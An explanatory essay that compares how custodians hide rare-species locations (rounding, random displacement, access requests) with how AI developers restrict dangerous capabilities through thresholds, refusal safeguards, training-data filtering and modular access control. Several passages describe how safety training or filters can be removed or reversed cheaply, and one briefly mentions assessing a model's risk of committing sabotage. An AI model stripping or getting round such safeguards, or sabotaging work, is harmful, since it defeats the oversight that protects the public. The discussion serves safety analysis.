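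They make an exception to the usual pattern for sites where reef fish gather to spawn. They judge the data useful for conservation but still recommend hiding both species and location, and releasing the data to researchers under confidentiality agreements. Fishing crews have wiped out such gatherings before, and keeping boats away from those in international waters is almost impossible.

Minderman, Cusack and colleagues objected in *Decision trees for data publishing may exacerbate conservation conflict* that the tree does not account for disagreement among the people affected. Tulloch and colleagues note, for example, that many fishers keep locations to themselves for fear of prosecution or new restrictions. A regulator would count the restrictions these fishers fear as a benefit of sharing the data.

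### One orchid, two answers

Suppose a botanist finds 60 plants of a new orchid on a limestone hill. About 40 similar hills lie within the same 10-kilometre square. Collectors pay well for related orchids, nobody guards the site, and the landowner allowed the survey on condition that the botanist kept it confidential. A company has applied to quarry several of the hills.

Under GBIF's test, collecting is a harmful activity and data would make it more likely, even though nobody has yet stolen this orchid. The species is vulnerable because there are only 60 plants, all in one place. Publishing the record would clearly increase the risk, because it gives coordinates to within a few metres and collectors don't have them. It would also betray the landowner's trust. A thief who knew only the 10-kilometre square would have 40 hills to search, so Category 2 seems right. If the square contained a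 single limestone hill, the orchid would belong in Category 1.

Under the decision tree, trade is the main threat to the orchid, sharing its location would make that threat worse, and the orchid has no protection. But the data could help, because the planning authority could refuse planning permission on the hill where the orchid grows. The recommendation is to publish the exact location and hide the orchid's name.

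Both procedures restrict the record, but the GBIF version blurs the location, while the other withholds the species' name. With the GBIF version, a planner knows that a rare orchid grows somewhere among 40 hills and has to request more detail to learn whether the quarry would destroy it. With the other version, the planner sees the conflict at once, but an experienced collector who saw a precise dot marked "restricted" on a limestone hill might well guess the species.

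Daly (2020) met a similar difficulty with a real species, the humphead wrasse, a large reef fish that fetches very high prices in the live fish trade. The study area in Seychelles lay outside any protected area, and the answer to whether the data could help was only "possibly, yes". The decision tree therefore led to two recommendations, hiding the name or hiding both the name and the location. Daly published the name and hid the location. That was probably the only practical choice, since a study of one species can hardly avoid naming it.

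The tree's result also depends heavily on which threat is ranked greatest. If the quarry were a greater danger to the orchid than collectors, Tulloch and colleagues' general advice would be to publish everything, because they reason that such sites face little known risk from visitors. That would be false here, and publishing the location to save the hill from the quarry could expose the orchid to thieves. GBIF's test avoids this mistake because any serious harmful activity is enough to make a species sensitive. A custodian could use GBIF's questions to identify the danger and the tree's questions about benefits to decide who needs the data. For the orchid, that would mean blurring the public record and giving the planning authority the exact location privately.

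### Sorting pathogen data by what a model could learn

In AI, one can classify the data a model learns from or the capabilities it acquires. Classifying data is closer to what a custodian of species-location records does. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank types of data by how much they are expected to help a model learn something dangerous. Each level adds to the controls of the level below.

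| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, a record of the user's stated intent |
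| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | A secure environment where researchers analyse data without taking it away |
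| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a full record of where data came from |

The case for the scheme rests on a few early experiments. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the viruses covered by BDL-1, and the model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on sequences from human viruses, it became better at predicting sequences it hadn't seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

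The scheme shares two features with the species procedures. It would cover only newly created data, consistent with Chapman's view that there is little point in restricting what is already public. It would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly could then save lives, the kind of benefit Tulloch and colleagues wanted custodians to consider.

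The levels also rest on a guess about how models learn. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous data links a virus's genes to its behaviour, so they rank it above plain genetic sequences. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can learn the rest of a virus's behaviour from BDL-1 data, restricting the higher levels will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

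The definitions are vague, too. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules that had scientists judge whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but define their own levels with the same phrase. They propose that an expert board fix this by writing specific rules for each level, naming the virus families, types of data and quantities it covers.

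### Capability thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models mostly classify capabilities. A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks of this kind.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The other two thresholds concern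 possible sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity is one of the fields in which Anthropic restricts its public models.

Unlike GBIF's categories, the weapons thresholds describe the attacker as well as the harm. This makes sense for AI capabilities because how much a model helps depends on what its user can already do.

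Anthropic's planned safeguards for the lower threshold include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and exemptions for trusted users. In effect, crossing the threshold creates a public tier and an approved tier, much as Category 2 does.

Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains, among other things, whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the company relies partly on the argument that other companies' models pose the same danger anyway, it must compare its models with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a large risk even if its own models add little to it. Chapman's rule about public data places no such duty on a custodian.

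According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone.

### Finding out what a model can do

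A species record gives a species, a date and a place. The identification may be wrong, but a custodian can learn everything the record contains by reading it carefully. The custodian is uncertain about whether poachers want the species and what else they know. An AI developer has the same uncertainty about attackers and must also discover what the model can do, because nobody can determine its abilities by inspecting its weights.

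Developers therefore test models, but when a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but an ordinary user might try the techniques it had missed.

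Repeated attempts can matter a great deal. Suppose that a model writes a working program to exploit a certain software flaw in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The attacker can run each program to see whether it works. With a pathogen, checking each attempt would take laboratory work, so repetition would help much less.

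Whether to restrict a model also depends on the tools it can use. Toh and Jain propose judging the whole system, including how independently it acts, because the same model is more dangerous when it can carry out long plans than when it only answers questions. They also warn that tests of an openly released model reveal little about the altered versions others make from it. Safety training is easier to undo than the rounding of a species' coordinates. One research team removed it from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

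Better models have not made the judgement simpler. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage.

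### GBIF's test reworded for a capability

With some changes, a developer could use Chapman's questions for a capability that might help an attacker.

| GBIF's question | Reworded for a capability | What a developer would need to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a human activity harm the species? | Do people attempt attacks that this capability would help with? | Crime and security reports; for rare attacks, mostly expert judgement |
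| Is there evidence of recent harm? | Have attackers already used AI in this way? | Records of misuse, which will be incomplete |
| Would available data make harm more likely? | Would access make attacks more likely or more damaging? | Trials that compare people working with and without the model |
| Is the species especially vulnerable? | Are the targets hard to defend or slow to recover? | Knowledge of defences such as patches and vaccines |
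| Is it vulnerable across its whole range? | Are some targets much better protected than others? | The same knowledge, sector by sector |
| Is the data detailed enough to enable harm? | Can the model give substantial help, using the tools and prompting an attacker would have? | Capability tests |
| Is it already public, or do likely wrongdoers know it? | Do open-weight models or other sources give equal help? | The same tests on those models |
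| Would disclosure damage a partnership? | Would release harm cooperation with defenders, such as software makers who need time to fix flaws? | Consultation with them |
| Could someone combine it with other public information? | Could someone combine the model with other tools or models to do what it can't do alone? | Tests of combinations, which can never cover them all |
| On balance, would release increase the risk? | Would release do more harm than good, counting what defenders would gain? | Judgement, with written reasons |
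| Which category applies? | Which users should get which version? | A scale of capability, which does not yet exist |

The questions about harm and vulnerability transfer easily to AI because they concern attackers and their targets. The question about detail is harder to transfer. A custodian can decide conclusively that a record is too vague to help a poacher, but tests that find no dangerous capability rule it out only for the tools, prompts and number of attempts that the testers used. The reworded question therefore needs a third possible answer, "not ruled out", which the developer should treat as a yes until better tests are available. Tulloch and colleagues give the same advice about species whose vulnerability is unknown.

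A developer would also find it harder to establish whether a capability is already public. It is easy to check whether a coordinate is on a website, but an open-weight model may match a restricted one at finding software flaws and be much worse at exploiting them. The developer would have to compare the models on the particular task, and repeat the comparison whenever a strong new open-weight model came out.

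Review dates would need to change for the same reason. Two to five years between reviews may be fine for an orchid, but even Anthropic's three to six months could be too long if someone found a much better way of prompting a model the week after a review. A developer could keep the regular date and also review early after certain events, such as the release of a new tool, the discovery of a new prompting technique or a case of misuse. Chapman's advice to reconsider a restriction whenever someone requests the data would also be useful, because repeated legitimate requests for the same blocked task would be a sign that the developer had restricted too much.

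The categories are the hardest part to transfer to AI. Location has a natural scale, so a custodian can make any record ten times coarser and know roughly how much larger an area a thief would have to search. Nobody has a comparable scale for skill at virology or hacking. A developer can block some tasks and allow others, but has to test the model each time to learn how much dangerous help it still gives.

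## The less precise version that everyone gets

Once a custodian has classed a species as sensitive, most people see only a blurred copy of its records. Blurring a location takes simple arithmetic, and anyone can work out the size of the area where the true location could be. The rough equivalents in AI are a model that refuses certain requests and a model trained without the dangerous material, but developers can't do a similar calculation for either.

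### Rounding a coordinate

Suppose a botanist finds a rare plant at 30.4172 degrees south, 140.3891 degrees east, an invented site in the South Australian outback. Four decimal places fix the position to within about ten metres. The custodian generalises the record by rounding both numbers.

| Rounded to | Published point | Size of cell | Area of cell | Distance from published point to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
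| 0.001 degree | 30.417 S, 140.389 E | 111 m by 96 m | 0.011 sq km | 24 m |
| 0.01 degree | 30.42 S, 140.39 E | 1.1 km by 0.96 km | 1.07 sq km | 320 m |
| 0.1 degree | 30.4 S, 140.4 E | 11.1 km by 9.6 km | 107 sq km | 2.2 km |
| 1 degree | 30 S, 140 E | 111 km by 96 km | 10,700 sq km | 60 km |

Every site within a cell rounds to the same published point. Someone who reads 30.4 S, 140.4 E learns that the plant grows between 30.35 and 30.45 degrees south and between 140.35 and 140.45 degrees east. It could be anywhere in those 107 square kilometres, up to 7.3 km from the published point. Dropping one more decimal place makes the area 100 times larger.

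The area also depends on latitude, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. A 0.1-degree cell covers about 124 square kilometres at the equator but only 62 at 60 degrees north, so under the same rule, someone looking for a plant in Shetland has about half as large an area to search as someone looking in Kenya. Custodians also have to convert degrees to kilometres correctly. Chapman's guide, in summarising New South Wales's rules, once gives 0.01 degree as about 10 km, though elsewhere it gives the correct figure of about 1 km. A custodian who relied on the misprint would leave a search area 100 times smaller than intended.

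Chapman wants custodians to state both how far they have rounded a record and how precise the stored original is. Otherwise a user may mistake the middle of a grid square for the location of a real sighting. South Africa's biodiversity institute rounds all its sensitive records to a quarter of a degree, which gives squares about 25 km across, and Chapman worries this could mislead people unless the institute explains it clearly. The middle of one such square is at 30.375 degrees south, which looks accurate to about 100 metres.

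### Moving the point at random

iNaturalist uses a different method, which it explains in *What is geoprivacy?*. It hides the true coordinates and shows a random point somewhere in a cell of 0.2 by 0.2 degrees that contains them. For the outback plant, the cell would cover about 427 square kilometres, and the point on the map could be as much as 29 km from the plant. iNaturalist also raises the record's stated uncertainty to the diagonal of the cell, replaces a street name with the name of the state, and in some cases cuts the date to a month.

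It does this automatically for species that disclosure would endanger, such as orchids that poachers want, and users can choose it for their own sightings. For a few species it hides the location completely. It discourages wider use of that setting because other users need a rough location to check the identification.

Chapman strongly recommends against randomisation. Custodians who answered his survey said it took more work, caused more mistakes and made the data less reliable. Some were comfortable showing that a species was somewhere in a large square but were "aghast" at faking a point. Randomisation replaces the true location with a false one that looks exact, while rounding only makes the location less precise. iNaturalist's version is milder because the true location is always inside the cell and the stated uncertainty covers it, but a user who ignores the uncertainty will still plot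 a false point.

Random displacement can also reveal a site if a database gives each sighting of the same nest a new random position within an area centred on the nest. The errors tend to cancel out, so the average of many published points will be close to the nest. Rounding avoids this problem because repeated sightings of one site always produce the same point. iNaturalist's random points are spread across a cell that isn't centred on the nest, so their average reveals only the middle of the cell.

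### Narrowing the search

A photograph may help a thief find an animal more easily than the published coordinates alone. Beery and Bondi (2021) tested how much it helps in *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?* Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically, and ecologists often publish the pictures with the camera's position moved at random by up to 1 km.

Beery and Bondi tried to locate one of 100 cameras at Mpala Research Centre, which covers about 200 square kilometres of Kenya. The camera's pictures showed reddish soil and a large rock, so they searched free satellite data for red ground near a sharp change in height. This narrowed the camera's likely position from all of Mpala to about 2.1 square kilometres. Adding a published position accurate to 1 km reduced the area to 0.26 square kilometres, which they thought someone could search on foot.

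A circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 square kilometres. Beery and Bondi report in their abstract that they reduced this area by 87 per cent, which would leave about 0.41 square kilometres, but their detailed results give 0.26, a reduction of about 92 per cent. Both figures are for one camera, which they picked because its surroundings looked recognisable. An existing AI system for locating photographs did much worse on the Mpala pictures, giving large areas of Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa as possible locations.

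AI has improved since then. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models did poorly on ordinary street scenes but reached 61 per cent accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 outdoor photographs, 145 of them natural scenes, after excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the place. Google's Gemini-3-Flash located 26 per cent of the photographs to within 1 km and 58 per cent to within 25 km, for about 17 cents each.

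A poacher who already has a 10 km cell would gain little from the 25 km result but could use the 1 km result. That result comes from a mixture of photos of streets, homes, people and countryside, though, and a close-up of a flower on bare ground has fewer clues than a street. But Shi and colleagues gave the model no hint of the location, whereas a blurred record gives the poacher a cell to start from. They found that climate, terrain and similar features mostly identified the region, while small distinctive details led to the exact place.

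A poacher doesn't need specialised software either. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that specialised systems had scored well partly by matching test pictures to others by the same photographer. When the researchers removed those other pictures, one leading system's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73 to 47 per cent, and two general-purpose models ranked first and second. According to *Bioacoustic Geolocation* (2025), the species audible in a sound recording can also narrow down its location. But most species' ranges are much larger than a 10 km cell, so this would seldom help someone who already has a blurred record.

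iNaturalist acknowledges that people can sometimes guess an obscured location. A photograph may show a landmark, or the same user may have posted an open sighting from nearby at about the same time. It advises users not to post such sightings. Chapman gives almost the opposite advice, recommending that custodians leave related records open, because removing the collector's name and number from the sensitive record is normally enough. The disagreement probably comes from the kind of record. A herbarium can take a collector's name off one specimen, but an iNaturalist sighting appears under its observer's account.

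Knowing a species' habitat can also narrow the search. A participant in *Is iNat Actually Helping Scientists?*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, pointed out that a cell may contain only one suitable site. If the outback plant grows only on gypsum, and gypsum covers 1 per cent of the cell's 107 square kilometres, a thief has about one square kilometre to search. Rounding to 0.1 degree then protects the plant about as well as rounding to 0.01 degree would protect one that could grow anywhere. A custodian can calculate this from a geological map and choose a larger cell.

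Photographs are harder to deal with. Shi and colleagues developed a method that replaces revealing details with ones that suggest a different place. It reduced the share of photographs that Gemini could locate to within 1 km from 26 per cent to 4 per cent. In a species database, this would falsify the evidence, as randomisation does. Cropping the background would keep the picture truthful, and Beery and Bondi suggest placing cameras where no horizon or landmark is visible. For sightings reported in real time, Fox and colleagues recommend delaying publication, which helps if the animal moves on but doesn't protect plants.

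### What blurred records cost researchers

Ecologists use occurrence records to build species distribution models. These statistical models use temperature, rainfall, elevation and other conditions at known sites to predict where else the species could live. A displaced record gives the model the wrong conditions. On a mountainside, a point 10 km away may be 1,000 metres higher, where the air is typically about 6 degrees Celsius colder.

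*Impact of obscured data on species distribution models* (2025) measured the effect for three endangered animals in South Korea: the gold-spotted pond frog, Reeves' turtle and a lizard called the Mongolia racerunner. The researchers collected exact locations, uploaded them to iNaturalist, and compared the originals with the obscured versions. The obscured points had significantly different elevations and habitats, and models built from them predicted different ranges. A conservation agency that relied on those predictions could protect the wrong land.

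The researchers also checked 170 published papers that used iNaturalist records, and only four mentioned that some records were obscured. Some of the other 166 may not have used obscured records, but the researchers concluded that most scientists don't know about the problem. A scientist who doesn't know a location is false has no reason to ask for the true one. This is partly a failure of documentation, since iNaturalist marks obscured sightings on its own maps.

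In *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation* (*Biological Conservation*, 2023), Contreras Díaz, Nori and colleagues made a similar complaint about iNaturalist's treatment of threatened species. Scientists who do notice obscured records may have to leave the species out. *Using unstructured crowd-sourced data to evaluate urban tolerance*, a study of how native animals cope with Los Angeles, dropped every species with more than 60 per cent of its records obscured. The rule was sensible, but a study that follows it may have nothing to report about the species that most need protection.

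Imprecise locations affect small-scale research more than large-scale research. A map of a bird's range across a continent loses little if each point is 5 km out, but the same error makes it impossible to study which ponds a frog uses. iNaturalist reduces this problem by using the true coordinates when someone searches by country, state or county, so a county's species list stays correct even though the points on its map are inaccurate.

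### A model that refuses

One AI counterpart to the blurred record is a model that can do the dangerous task but refuses to do it for the public. Anthropic's Fable is an example. It is the same underlying model as Mythos, with safeguards added. This resembles a database in which the exact coordinates stay in a private field and the public sees something else. It also follows Chapman's rule that a custodian should alter only the copy it distributes.

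A rounded coordinate doesn't contain the missing digits, so users can't extract them with clever questions, but a model that refuses a request still has the whole capability. According to Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, this is true whether the developer trains the model to refuse or adds filters and classifiers. If a user gets a dangerous request past the safeguards, the answer may be as good as an approved user would get.

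A developer that hosts the model can watch for such requests and respond. Once it releases the weights, others can remove the safety training, as researchers did with Llama 2, or run the model without the classifiers. A model that refuses these requests is therefore a reasonable public version if the developer hosts it, but a poor one if the weights are released.

### A model that never learned

The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data. This is closer to rounding coordinates, because the developer tries to leave the sensitive part out of what it distributes. It is also one of the few precautions that could still work after an open-weight release.

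Moonshot removed training material to weaken the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

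According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the skill to security content in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming. However, finding flaws in a program depends largely on understanding it, and the company wanted its model to be very good at understanding programs.

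The timing probably also limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so cuts to the new training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot told reporters that it aimed not to release open weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a more limited aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 per cent. The argument is that a release adds little danger if people can already get a comparable model, so it is only as strong as the comparison between the models. A custodian who rounds a coordinate to 0.1 degree aims for more, because the site should stay hard to find whatever other custodians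 publish.

### Filtering biology data

Filtering has had stronger effects in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To filter the training data, they listed terms common in texts about dual-use biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number removed at that stage.

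The filtered models did badly on questions about biology relevant to weapons but no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 training steps meant to teach them the missing knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. The filter had removed knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so it would help most where the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. This may also explain part of the contrast with Kimi, because a filter can identify the documents that a test of biological facts depends on, while hacking uses skills common to all programming.

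Ten thousand steps also offers less security than it suggests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to retrain a model.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement.

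From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. The filter therefore limited the ability it targeted without holding back the rest, and its effect grew with model size.

The effect varied widely across viruses. In the largest model, the correlation fell by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins, but by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. When the team removed only some viral families, the loss was mostly confined to those families. This is encouraging for schemes, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, that would control access to selected data.

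Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself. Rathi and Radford (2026) were more hopeful. They wrote in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that restoring removed material would be fairly efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The cost rose with model size in Maiwald's experiment, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

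### One original, several versions

A custodian keeps one exact record and can instantly produce a copy at any level of precision. A developer that relies on filtering training data may have to train a separate model for each group of users, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. If Rathi and Radford are right, the developer could instead train the public version first and later add the removed material to a version for approved users.

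Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose building the versions together. Their model has a large core and a small module for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A text about virology always changes the virology module during training, but changes the core only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module on for a vetted virologist and off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions, using about a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models.

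This is the closest AI equivalent to storing one record and publishing it at several levels of precision. With the modules off, the models were about as resistant to retraining as models that had never seen the data, though the test involved only a small amount of retraining. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, so nobody yet knows whether the method works at the scale of today's leading models.

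In an experiment with children's stories, researchers treated stories about deadlines as a restricted subject and switched off the model's module for them. The model still predicted these stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never been trained on deadline stories did slightly better, matching an ordinary model at 65 per cent of its training. Stories about other subjects contain most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline.

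### Why the remainder is hard to measure

Rounding treats every location in a cell alike, so a custodian can calculate how many locations remain possible. If the stored coordinates have four decimal places and the published ones have one, there are 1,000 possible latitudes and 1,000 possible longitudes, or a million locations. The custodian can work this out before publishing, without testing whether poachers can find the site. Photographs and habitat maps can narrow the possibilities, but they are separate sources that the custodian can examine or withhold one at a time.

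With a model, the developer is uncertain about what the released version itself can do. Training spreads what the model learns across its weights, and harmless material may teach much of what the developer removed. Deleting 8 per cent of the documents doesn't remove 8 per cent of any ability. The influenza result shows that a filter can remove a whole category of data and leave performance on part of that category almost unchanged. The developer can find out the filter's effect only by training and testing the model, and a different test may give a different answer.

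Test scores also have no fixed relation to harm. With the cuts, Kimi scored 81 per cent, 9.5 points lower than without them. If an attacker needs to exploit only one of two flaws, and the model's chances on the two are independent, it succeeds 96 per cent of the time with the cuts and 99 per cent without them, a difference of less than three points. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates their measurements into biological risk.

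A developer can still learn something useful by testing the public version as a capable attacker would use it, with search tools and after some retraining. Moonshot's comparison of versions with and without the cuts is a good start, and other developers could publish similar comparisons. As with any capability test, the result is only a minimum, because an attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did.

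## How databases and journals answer a request for exact locations

A scientist who can't work with a blurred record, or a consultant surveying the site of a new quarry, has to ask the custodian for the exact location. Custodians usually require a form and a signed agreement, and someone who knows the data decides whether to grant the request. On the form, requesters mainly state what they want and why, and they provide little evidence that they are honest.

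### One request, several custodians

Until recently, anyone who wanted restricted records from several Australian states had to find the custodians and apply to each. ARDC's *Restricted Access Species Data Pathways From Decision Making to Research* cites the 2019–20 bushfires as an example of the trouble this caused. Planning the recovery required exact records from different states, but these were in separate databases with different licences.

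Between February 2021 and March 2023, the Atlas of Living Australia led a project with 13 partners to fix this. They wrote a national framework of shared principles, which has no legal force, and set up the Restricted Access Species Data Service, a website that forwards requests. The service is still in use, according to *Restricted Access Species Data Service*, a page by Gaia Resources, the contractor that built the first version.

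Suppose a university ecologist wants to know where princess parrots go in dry years. The parrots wander across the deserts of Western Australia, the Northern Territory and South Australia, and data custodians may restrict access to their locations because illegal collectors want the birds.

The ecologist submits one request, which the service sends to custodians in all three places at once. Tania Laity, a policy officer at the Atlas, told ARDC that the partners had agreed on a single set of fields for the whole country, so all the custodians can work from the same information. Each custodian decides about its own records. If a custodian agrees, the service passes the data and the legal agreement between custodian and ecologist. The national framework offers standard clauses for that agreement.

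The service holds no data itself, so it doesn't create a national collection of parrot sites for a thief to break into. It keeps an audit trail of each request's progress and gives each request a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give their articles. Because the records are restricted, a reader who doubts the ecologist's map can't simply download them, and may not know which ones to ask for. The DOI lets the reader find the original request and make the same one.

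The service saves the ecologist from writing three applications, but it doesn't make the custodians use the same standard, so one request can still bring three different answers. If South Australia refused and the other two agreed, the ecologist's map would stop at the South Australian border, even if the parrots lived on both sides. The launch announcement, Atlas of Living Australia's *Launching the National Framework for the Sharing of Restricted Access Species Data*, describes the service as being for researchers and "other trusted data users" but doesn't define who counts as trusted.

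Other organisations have taken up the framework. Clausen (2023) announced in *NatureMapr signs up to RASD* that the citizen-science platform NatureMapr had joined. According to the Atlas of Living Australia (2025), Laity and her colleague Cam Slatyer are also leading an international group developing a data standard for restricted species records.

### Asking each custodian separately

On Britain's NBN Atlas, requesters contact the data suppliers themselves. Someone who finds blurred records of a rare orchid filters the search results to see which organisations supplied them, then looks up each organisation's email address and sends it a form. An organisation that agrees changes the access settings on the requester's account.

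Even then, the exact locations appear only in a spreadsheet that the requester downloads, not on the website. The NBN Atlas adds columns to it for the grid reference, the coordinates, their uncertainty and the written description of the place. Those columns are blank for records from any organisation that hasn't agreed.

NBN Atlas' *Request Access to Supplied Resolution Form* (2024) has six questions, which cover the purpose of the request, the species, the datasets, the area, the years and the requester's account email address. None covers the requester's employer, qualifications or identity. A person who wants every restricted species can write "Sensitive species" in the box. The organisation that receives the form may already know the requester or may ask for more information, but the form doesn't require either.

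*Biological Databases of South Australia* (2023) sets out how the state's Department for Environment and Water handles requests. The department asks for a proposed use, an area and a list of species. It then quotes a price, starting at A$119 for staff time, and waits for the client to accept it in writing. The client generally has to sign a licence agreement before receiving the data, and should allow two weeks.

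The department divides its sensitive datasets into two groups. It can release the first group to approved clients under the licence, and it automatically includes those datasets in custom requests. It needs written permission from the dataset's owner to release data from the second group. The scrutiny a request receives therefore depends partly on who collected the data, and two records of the same orchid could fall into different groups.

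Finland's national database resembles the Australian service but collects more information about the people involved. FinBIF's *Data Requests for Utilizing Restricted Data* requires people who need data for their job to apply from an account with a work email address and to name everyone in their organisation who will handle the data. One or more people decide on access to each dataset, so a request can be approved in part. Requesters can download whatever the owners have approved so far without waiting for the remaining decisions, but this halts the rest of the request.

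Many museums and herbaria publish their specimen records on websites that run on Symbiota software. Symbiota Support Hub's *Symbiota Redacted Data Request* asks researchers and public land managers to describe the data they need and how they will use it. The support staff then send a summary to the administrators of the relevant collections, who can opt out before anyone releases the data. An administrator who never opens the email therefore seems to count as having agreed, whereas under the British procedure the requester gets no data if the email goes unread.

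On iNaturalist, individual observers can share their hidden coordinates with people they trust, so a botanist who wants an orchid's exact location may only have to persuade the amateur who recorded it.

### Approval by degrees in New South Wales

In most of these procedures, a successful requester gets the exact location, but in New South Wales this isn't always so. According to GBIF's 2020 guide, the state divides sensitive species into three categories, and a licence has a different effect in each.

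| Category | What the public gets | What a licensed client gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No records | No records |
| 2 | Location to 0.1 degree (about 10 km) | Location to 0.01 degree (about 1 km) |
| 3 | Location to 0.01 degree (about 1 km) | Exact location |

The state can make exceptions in Category 2 for some government agencies and certain kinds of research. Other licence holders can narrow a location only to about a square kilometre.

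Giving out a less exact location makes sense when an honest visitor could do harm. GBIF's *Report on Dealing with Sensitive Data* (2008) lists three stream frogs among the state's Category 2 species, all threatened by chytrid fungus disease. A careful biologist can carry the fungus from one stream to another on wet boots. Checking that biologist's credentials would not protect the frogs, but a less exact location might.

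In 2007 the state classed only 149 of its 1,010 threatened species as sensitive, with one in Category 1, 75 in Category 2 and 73 in Category 3. The Atlas of Living Australia (2023) reports that the sensitive-species policy followed five years of internal discussion and negotiation. The department could put the policy into practice when it gave outside clients a secure login to its database in 2011.

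### What the forms establish

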